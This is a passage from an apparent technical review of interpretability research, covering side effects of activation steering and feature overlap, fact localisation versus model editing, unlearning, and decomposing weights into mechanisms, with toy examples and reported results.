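| A subspace from alignment search | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| The same, trained for isolation too | 60.1% | 65.6% |

These scores are weaker than they look, because an intervention that did nothing would score about 50% by failing every Cause test and passing every Iso test. The autoencoder was also fairly small, with 16,384 features, and was trained without labels. Training that directly rewarded isolation clearly helped, which suggests that ordinary alignment search changes other properties partly because its training does not discourage this.

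An intervention can also have a low rate of side effects because it is weak. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) compared three methods on Llama 3.1 8B and counted a side effect each time the model no longer correctly answered a question about an unrelated third concept.

| Method | Intended effect | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's own method | 0.56 | 0.21 |
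| Directions from a linear classifier | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Averages over inputs | 0.16 | 0.06 |

Averaging had the fewest side effects, but relative to its intended effect it was no more selective than the paper's method.

Features can look separate when one observes them and still have tangled effects. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most autoencoder features predicted only one of these concepts. The researchers then steered the feature that best matched each concept and used probes on the final layer to measure what changed. They defined selectivity as

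selectivity = effect on the target ÷ sum of the effects on values of other concepts

Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across the tested autoencoders and models. At 0.25, the unintended effects add up to four times the intended one, though they are spread over several values of three other concepts. One possible reason for low selectivity is that the features that respond to a concept in the input often differ from those that control it in the output.

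Steering two features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so interactions between features can't explain the poor selectivity. The plane shows how both results can be true. Adding w1 changes feature 2's readout by −0.5, adding w2 changes it by 1, and adding both changes it by 0.5. The effects add exactly, even though each intervention also changes the other feature's readout.

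In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó (2026) looked for features that detect ungrammatical sentences. Ablating such a feature should make ungrammatical sentences more probable, leave the probability of grammatical ones unchanged, and affect ungrammatical sentences more than grammatical ones. They tested thirteen kinds of grammatical error in six models, and only one of the 78 combinations passed all three tests with statistical significance. In GPT-2, ablating fifteen candidates for subject–verb agreement raised the average log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26, but it also raised that of grammatical ones by 0.23. Ablating only the top candidate didn't fix this. The autoencoders or the researchers' method of choosing features may have caused the failure, so it doesn't show that the models have no such detectors.

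### Side effects that overlap doesn't explain

The largest set of measurements comes from Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They steered three models towards behaviours such as thoroughness or concision, and another model scored the resulting text for 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs they tested showed a significant side effect, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Steering in random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points.

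Overlap between directions doesn't seem to explain all of these side effects, because the best of several similarity measures explained at most 23% of the variation. Overlap is also symmetric (w1·w2 = w2·w1), while many side effects weren't. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it *less* thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

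The geometry of one layer is therefore only part of the explanation, because later layers transform the change before it reaches the output and can transform each direction differently. Ong and colleagues predicted side effects better by estimating how a change travels to a later layer, then applying a probe for the other behaviour there. This method doesn't require steering the model, and it correctly predicted whether a major side effect would be an increase or a decrease in 68 to 78% of the cases it flagged.

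### Training features to be almost orthogonal

If overlap causes some of the trouble, one could try to train it away. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, did this with Gemma 2 2B and a sparse autoencoder of 65,536 features. They first trained the autoencoder further on mathematics problems, with a penalty on overlap:

loss = reconstruction error + λ × sum of (w_j·w_k)² over pairs of features

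To save computation, they penalised only a random sample of 1,024 features at each step. They then froze the feature directions, inserted the autoencoder halfway through the model so that all information had to pass through it, and fine-tuned the model around it.

They also proved an upper bound on how much an intervention's results can differ from those of a perfectly isolated one. Part of the bound grows with the squared overlaps. In the plane, changing one feature by 1 changes each of the other two readouts by −0.5, so the squares of these changes sum to 0.5.

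The penalty can't make this many features perpendicular, because the activation has only 2,304 dimensions. By a standard bound that Shi and colleagues give, the squared disturbances must average at least

(65,536 − 2,304) ÷ 2,304 ≈ 27

per feature when its value changes by 1. Spread evenly, this would be an overlap of only about 0.02 with each other feature, which a nonlinear step can often filter out. Training for orthogonality can therefore spread interference thinly, but can't eliminate it unless the model uses far fewer features.

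To test the result, the researchers swapped the feature for one man's name with the feature for another in 3,960 versions of word problems. With the strongest penalty, the model used the new name 74.9% of the time, compared with 62.2% without the penalty. Its ability to solve the problems didn't change significantly. In a similar experiment on Llama 3.2 1B, the new name also appeared more often as the penalty increased.

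The name result mainly shows that the intervention became more effective. There is less evidence that it became more isolated. The overlap in wording between the original and altered solutions rose only from 0.763 to 0.773, and it was lower with the two weaker penalties than with no penalty. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that changing a name shouldn't affect the arithmetic, so preserving the right answer is an easy test. Swapping animals was more promising, with 72.5% of problems solved under the strongest penalty and 62.8% without it.

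Accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems didn't fall, but the strongest penalty left the model using about two thirds as many features, so some of the improvement may come from the model representing less. The two training stages took about 24 hours on four large GPUs, which is a lot of compute for a model this small. The method also changes the network, so it may produce a model that is easier to control without revealing how the original one worked.

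### When a side effect is a fact about the model

Isolation tests treat any change in a second property as a mistake, even when that property should change. If an intervention changes Paris's country to Japan, a model that infers the continent from the country should place Paris in Asia. *RAVEL* would penalise the intervention for this, and would give a better score to one that changed the country but left the continent as Europe.

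Correlated features may also overlap because the overlap is useful. Shi and colleagues describe toy models in which features that often occur together get similar directions, so that each helps to reconstruct the other. These models learn the overlap, but projecting out one direction is still a poor way to remove one feature. Subtracting the feature's contribution would work if the two features sometimes occur separately and researchers can learn both directions.

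In *RAVEL*, all five methods that used labels had difficulty separating country from language and latitude from longitude, despite their different training objectives. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence about how the model organises its knowledge. That is plausible, but all five methods searched the residual stream at the last token of the city's name, so the model could still represent these properties separately elsewhere.

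When the side effects depend on the method, the intervention is more likely to be causing them. *SteeringSafety* (2025) used two methods to steer Llama-3.1-8B away from one kind of hallucination. One also reduced a second kind, while the other made it worse. Similarly, Ong and colleagues found that a single pattern, roughly a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, explained 64% of the variation in the effects of steering. The strongest pattern in text from the unsteered models explained at most 10%. The two figures describe different kinds of data, but the gap suggests that steering makes a connection much stronger than it is in ordinary use.

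Correlations in the data used to find the features seem to matter less. Mueller and colleagues varied the correlation between two concepts from 0.1 to 0.9 when training their autoencoders, and the pattern of side effects stayed much the same. However, they didn't retrain the language models, so they didn't test the effect of correlations that the models had learned from their own training data.

Cities that share a country but not a language could help test whether a supposed country feature also carries separate information about language. Suppose we patch this feature from Zurich into a prompt asking for Geneva's main language. If the model infers language from country, the patch should change nothing, because both cities are in Switzerland. If the answer changes from French to German, the patched subspace must carry information about language that doesn't come from the country.

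## Mechanisms that share the same weights

A network uses the same weights for every input, so a weight that helps it pick a name in one sentence may help it close a bracket in another. Researchers use the term "mechanism" for the part of the weights that carries out one such operation. Mechanisms can overlap within a weight matrix, much as features overlap within an activation, so removing one can damage the others.

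### One run or every run

An intervention on an activation lasts for a single run. Ablating a head while a model processes a sentence about Mary and John has no effect on how the model processes the next input. Setting the head's output weights to zero instead removes the head from every run, including runs on inputs that the researcher did not test.

On any one input, though, the two can be the same experiment. Suppose a component has activation c, and its output weights W write Wc to the residual stream. Let P be the matrix that removes one direction from c. Then

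W(Pc) = (WP)c

so removing the direction from the activation has the same result as removing it from the weights, provided that the activation edit covers every position in the text. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that everything later in the network is then the same too. In five small trained networks, the two edits differed by less than 0.00001 logits, which is rounding error. A researcher who ablates an activation on 100 prompts therefore learns exactly what the weight edit would do to those prompts, but not what it would do to any others.

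### Two mechanisms in one matrix

Consider a weight matrix with two input neurons, h1 and h2, and two outputs. Mechanism A reads the direction (1, 1)/√2 and writes to output 1. Mechanism B reads (1, −1)/√2 and writes to output 2. Together they give

output 1 = (h1 + h2)/√2

output 2 = (h1 − h2)/√2

Both input neurons serve both mechanisms. The table compares two ways of trying to remove A.

| Input | Intact outputs | First neuron's weights deleted | A's part deleted |
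|---|---|---|---|
| A's direction, (0.71, 0.71) | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) |
| B's direction, (0.71, −0.71) | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) |

Deleting the first neuron's weights halves both mechanisms and makes each one affect the other's output, whereas deleting A's part removes A completely and leaves B intact. A's part is a rank-one matrix, meaning it reads from one direction and writes to one direction. In this example it consists of the weights leading to output 1, so it would be easy to find. If we rotated the outputs, A's part would be spread over all four weights, but subtracting it would work just as well.

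The first neuron's weights also form a rank-one matrix, which reads the direction (1, 0) and writes equally to both outputs. We could therefore divide the same four weights into A and B or into one part per neuron, and either way the parts would sum to the original weights. A and B are the better division only because the inputs lie along the directions that A and B read.

### Three mechanisms in two dimensions

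Clean removal fails when there are more mechanisms than dimensions. Suppose each of three mechanisms reads one of the three directions from the discussion of superposition, which are 120 degrees apart in a plane, and writes along that same direction. The three rank-one parts add up to a matrix that multiplies every activation by 1.5.

Now delete mechanism 1, which reads and writes (1, 0). The matrix then multiplies the first entry by 0.5 and the second by 1.5.

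| Active feature | Its readout before | Its readout after |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Feature 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Feature 3 | 1.5 | 1.25 |

A third of the response to feature 1 remains, because the other two mechanisms also respond to its direction. The responses to features 2 and 3 fall, because mechanism 1 had been contributing to them. No choice of three directions avoids this, since at most two directions in a plane can be perpendicular to each other.

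The finished matrix also contains no record of the three mechanisms, because two mechanisms that each multiply one entry by 1.5 would produce exactly the same weights.

Nonlinear steps can help. If each mechanism had its own neuron, with a ReLU after the reading, mechanisms 1 and 3 would stay off when only feature 2 was active, so deleting mechanism 1 would not affect feature 2. But this requires as many neurons as mechanisms. In a network with fewer neurons, the mechanisms have to share them.

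### Patching and ablating the same site

Even a researcher who has isolated a mechanism can get conflicting answers about its importance. Khemais models a yes-or-no decision as the sign of a score, to which several parts of the network contribute. Patching a part from a donor input into a receiving input changes the score by a different amount from ablating it:

change from patching = contribution on the donor − contribution on the receiver

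change from ablation = −(contribution on the receiver)

Suppose two parts each contribute −0.5 to the score on the receiving input, for a total of −1, and 1 each on the donor, for a total of 2. Patching either part from the donor raises the score on the receiving input to 0.5 and flips the decision. Ablating either part raises it only to −0.5, which leaves the decision unchanged. Neither part has responded to the loss of the other, although the result looks like self-repair.

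Deleting the same contribution from the activation instead of the weights would produce exactly the same disagreement with patching, because W(Pc) = (WP)c. The weights therefore do not cause the disagreement, although Khemais presents it as a difference between activation patching and weight ablation.

Khemais tested whether trained networks behave like this, using four-layer transformers that look up a value for a given key. One marker means that the next symbol is the key itself, and another means that it is a coded key, which the network has to decode first. In one network, patching the first-layer MLP between the two kinds of prompt flipped 85% of answers. Ablating the weights at the same site left 57% of answers correct.

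In another network, ablating one attention head made it decode 93% of uncoded keys as if they were coded, while it still handled 96% of coded keys correctly. Ablating that head together with the MLP in the same layer instead made the network treat 98% of coded keys as uncoded and handle nearly all uncoded keys correctly. Either ablation alone would have given good evidence for a wrong account of what the head does.

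The theory rules out such a reversal if both ablations remove the whole difference between the two kinds of prompt, and remove equal and opposite amounts from them. The larger ablation was far from meeting the second condition. More generally, removing a head changes the input to the MLP after it, which the simplest version of the theory ignores. Across 39 ablations in five networks, the theory predicted the answers less well when this interaction was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83. A cut-off that separated good predictions from bad ones in the first 14 ablations failed in nine cases in the full set. The interaction is therefore worth measuring, but the theory does not establish how large it can be before the predictions become unreliable.

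### Where a fact is and where to edit it

It seems sensible to change a fact stored in a model by finding where it is stored and editing the weights there. ROME, an editing method from 2022, makes a rank-one change to the output weights of one MLP. It targets early-to-middle layers because a method called causal tracing had found the largest average effects there.

Causal tracing, a form of denoising, adds noise to the initial representation of the sentence's subject, restores the original MLP outputs a few layers at a time, and measures how much of the right answer's lost probability comes back. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether causal tracing predicts where editing works. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly. For each fact, they used ROME at nine layers to make the model give a false answer,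 for example that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden.

The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the edits' success. Adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Tracing had little variation to explain in that comparison, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. But the result also held for three other editing methods and for other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Averaged over these combinations, the layer explained only 58.5% of the variance. Much of the variance was therefore left for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

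Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, and that some happen to do so. A strong edit in one layer can override what the other layers add to the residual stream. Tracing therefore helps show where a model carries a fact, while editing shows where someone can force a different answer.

Inferring a location from a successful edit is also unreliable. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tried to make Alpaca-7B more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. With a simple edit based on average activations, heads chosen by probing worked much better than random ones. When they optimised the edit separately for each set of heads, random heads often matched those chosen by probing and did nearly as well as editing all the heads. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that were equally effective, though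 none of these had a high probing accuracy.

Later work on facts is mixed. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing can depend on the wording of the prompt. Tracing located the Eiffel Tower's city at layer 16 for one sentence and at layers 12 and 20 for two rewordings, so it is a poor guide to a single layer. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing with editing in two models that write by filling in masked words. Across layers, the two had a correlation of 0.98 in one model and 0.33 in the other. The higher figure does not contradict Hase and colleagues, since tracing could identify the best layers overall without showing which layer suits a particular fact.

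Location seems to matter more when the goal is to erase information permanently. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted the personal details of invented people in models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They split the people into six groups and restricted training on each group's text to its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights, so they knew where the details were. Existing unlearning methods stopped the models from giving the details but largely missed the right weights, and attacks could bring the details back. A simple method aimed at the right weights erased the details much more reliably. Ordinary training does not confine facts in this way, so the experiment shows that knowing a fact's location helps to erase it, but not that facts learned in ordinary training have such a location.

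Facts that models learned in the normal way provide some support. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), edits to the parts that look up a fact held up better against reworded questions and retraining than edits to parts chosen by tracing effects on the output. The location of a mechanism can also go out of date, because every edit changes the network. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) reports that circuits made mostly of attention heads changed drastically during further training, while circuits for factual knowledge, which consist mostly of MLPs, changed much less.

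### Splitting weights into mechanisms

The two-by-two example was easy because we knew the mechanisms in advance. Parameter decomposition methods are meant to discover unknown mechanisms. The goal is to find parts that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed for each input.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition in 2025. It used gradients to estimate which parts of a network an input needed, and it recovered known mechanisms in toy networks. But each part had its own value for every weight, so storing one took as much memory as the whole network. Later that year, stochastic parameter decomposition replaced these parts with rank-one parts of single weight matrices, and tested which ones an input needed by weakening parts at random. Researchers used it on harder toy networks and on one layer of GPT-2 small.

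One of the toy networks processes 100 input features, and decomposition finds 100 mechanisms in its first matrix, one for each feature. These methods can find more mechanisms than a matrix has dimensions because they evaluate each part by its effect on the final output, after nonlinear steps may have filtered out interference.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, made the test stricter. An additional network estimates an importance g for every part at every position in the text, from 0 to 1. They then run the model with altered weights:

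W′ = m_1 P_1 + m_2 P_2 + … , where each m_c lies between g_c and 1

Here P_c is a rank-one part and m_c is its strength. A part with an importance of 1 keeps its full strength, while a part with an importance of 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. The output should stay the same for every permitted combination of strengths. There are too many combinations to test them all, so the method tries random ones and uses gradient ascent to search for the ones that change the output most. This adversarial search gives the method its name, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). Training reduces the resulting errors and penalises high total importance, parts that are important for many inputs, and any difference between the sum of the parts and the original weights.

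Testing all combinations matters when parts cancel each other out. Suppose one part adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one shifts it by 3, so VPD must treat both as important.

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 24 matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out only the matrices that convert tokens to activations and back. About 10,000 parts remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each position. The parts in attention layers typically spanned several heads, so ablating heads one at a time would not have isolated them.

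The decomposition is still only approximate. With every part at full strength, the model predicted text as well as the original had after 82% of its training. With only the parts whose importance was above 0.5, it did as well as the original had after 8%. A longer search for damaging combinations also broke the model, raising the divergence from the original output (0 for identical predictions) from 0.83 after 20 search steps to 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that complete robustness is desirable, but by their own definition a part is unimportant only if the model can spare it in every combination.

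The parts also vary between runs. In two full decompositions of this model that started from different random values, a part's closest match in the other run had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5, where 1 would mean the same direction. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) quotes this figure and reports much closer agreement for decompositions of only the mechanisms behind two prompts.

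### Narrower targets and larger models

In Vigouroux and Sharkey's method, researchers choose the inputs they want to explain, and a catch-all part absorbs every mechanism those inputs do not use. Training also includes ordinary text, so that the other parts interfere with it as little as possible.

The researchers applied the method to a 12-layer transformer with 85 million parameters, not counting those that represent tokens. The two target prompts were "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers almost always complete with "np" and "pd". The method found 248 parts. Removing the parts specific to one prompt erased that completion and left the model's behaviour on other text almost unchanged. The researchers also swapped the directions that two pairs of parts write to, and the model then completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np". The swap is better evidence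 than the deletions, because the training had not rewarded parts for being swappable.

Training needs the ordinary text as well as the two prompts. A decomposition trained on the prompts alone reproduced both completions correctly, but removing any of its parts badly disrupted other text, because the prompts had left the parts' effect on all other inputs arbitrary.

Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge that memorised phrases are an easy case. They also targeted CSS, the language that styles web pages, in the four-layer model from the VPD experiments. They found 1,638 parts that served CSS, but many also served other kinds of text, so they could not delete the model's CSS ability by removing them all. Instead, they removed parts specific to CSS, such as one that responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python, which damaged the ability but did not delete it.

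*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) decomposes the weights of a much larger model by tying them to activations. A sparse autoencoder determines which features are active, and each part of a weight matrix switches on when its feature does. The parts must together reproduce the matrix's output, so training does not have to run the rest of the network.

The largest model they tested was Qwen-3-8B, but they decomposed only one of its matrices. They gave a language model four examples that activated one part and a fifth that activated a different part, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 22% for parts from VPD and 20% for guessing. The researchers then deleted the parts that most affected a chosen feature. The resulting change was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they deleted random parts, whereas deleting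 VPD's parts gave no more concentrated a change than deleting random ones.

In GPT-2 small, Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 matrices and traced the indirect object circuit through them. They found that part of one duplicate token head and part of one induction head both feed the same S-inhibition head. Deleting a matching pair of parts from that head's query and key weights largely suppressed its usual attention pattern.

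They left out VPD's requirement that a model should still work when any combination of its unneeded parts is removed, because including it had mixed or harmful effects on their scores. The resulting parts are therefore easier to interpret, but there is less reason to think the network uses them as separate mechanisms.

Arora and colleagues extended Matryoshka attribution from activations to the differences between two versions of a model's weights. They found that a small fraction of these differences could account for a particular change in behaviour.

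### Training networks to share less

Another option is to train a network whose mechanisms overlap less. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They looked for the smallest part of the network that could still do a simple task, such as closing a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit they found for this task, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type.

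These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well. But making the weights sparser without enlarging the network makes it less capable. Larger sparse networks offer a better trade-off between capability and interpretability, though Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of similar ability.

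Less sharing may also make editing safer. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) tested three unlearning methods on the same data, varying only the model. With all three methods, models that represented the unwanted knowledge more separately gave a better balance between removing it and keeping the rest.
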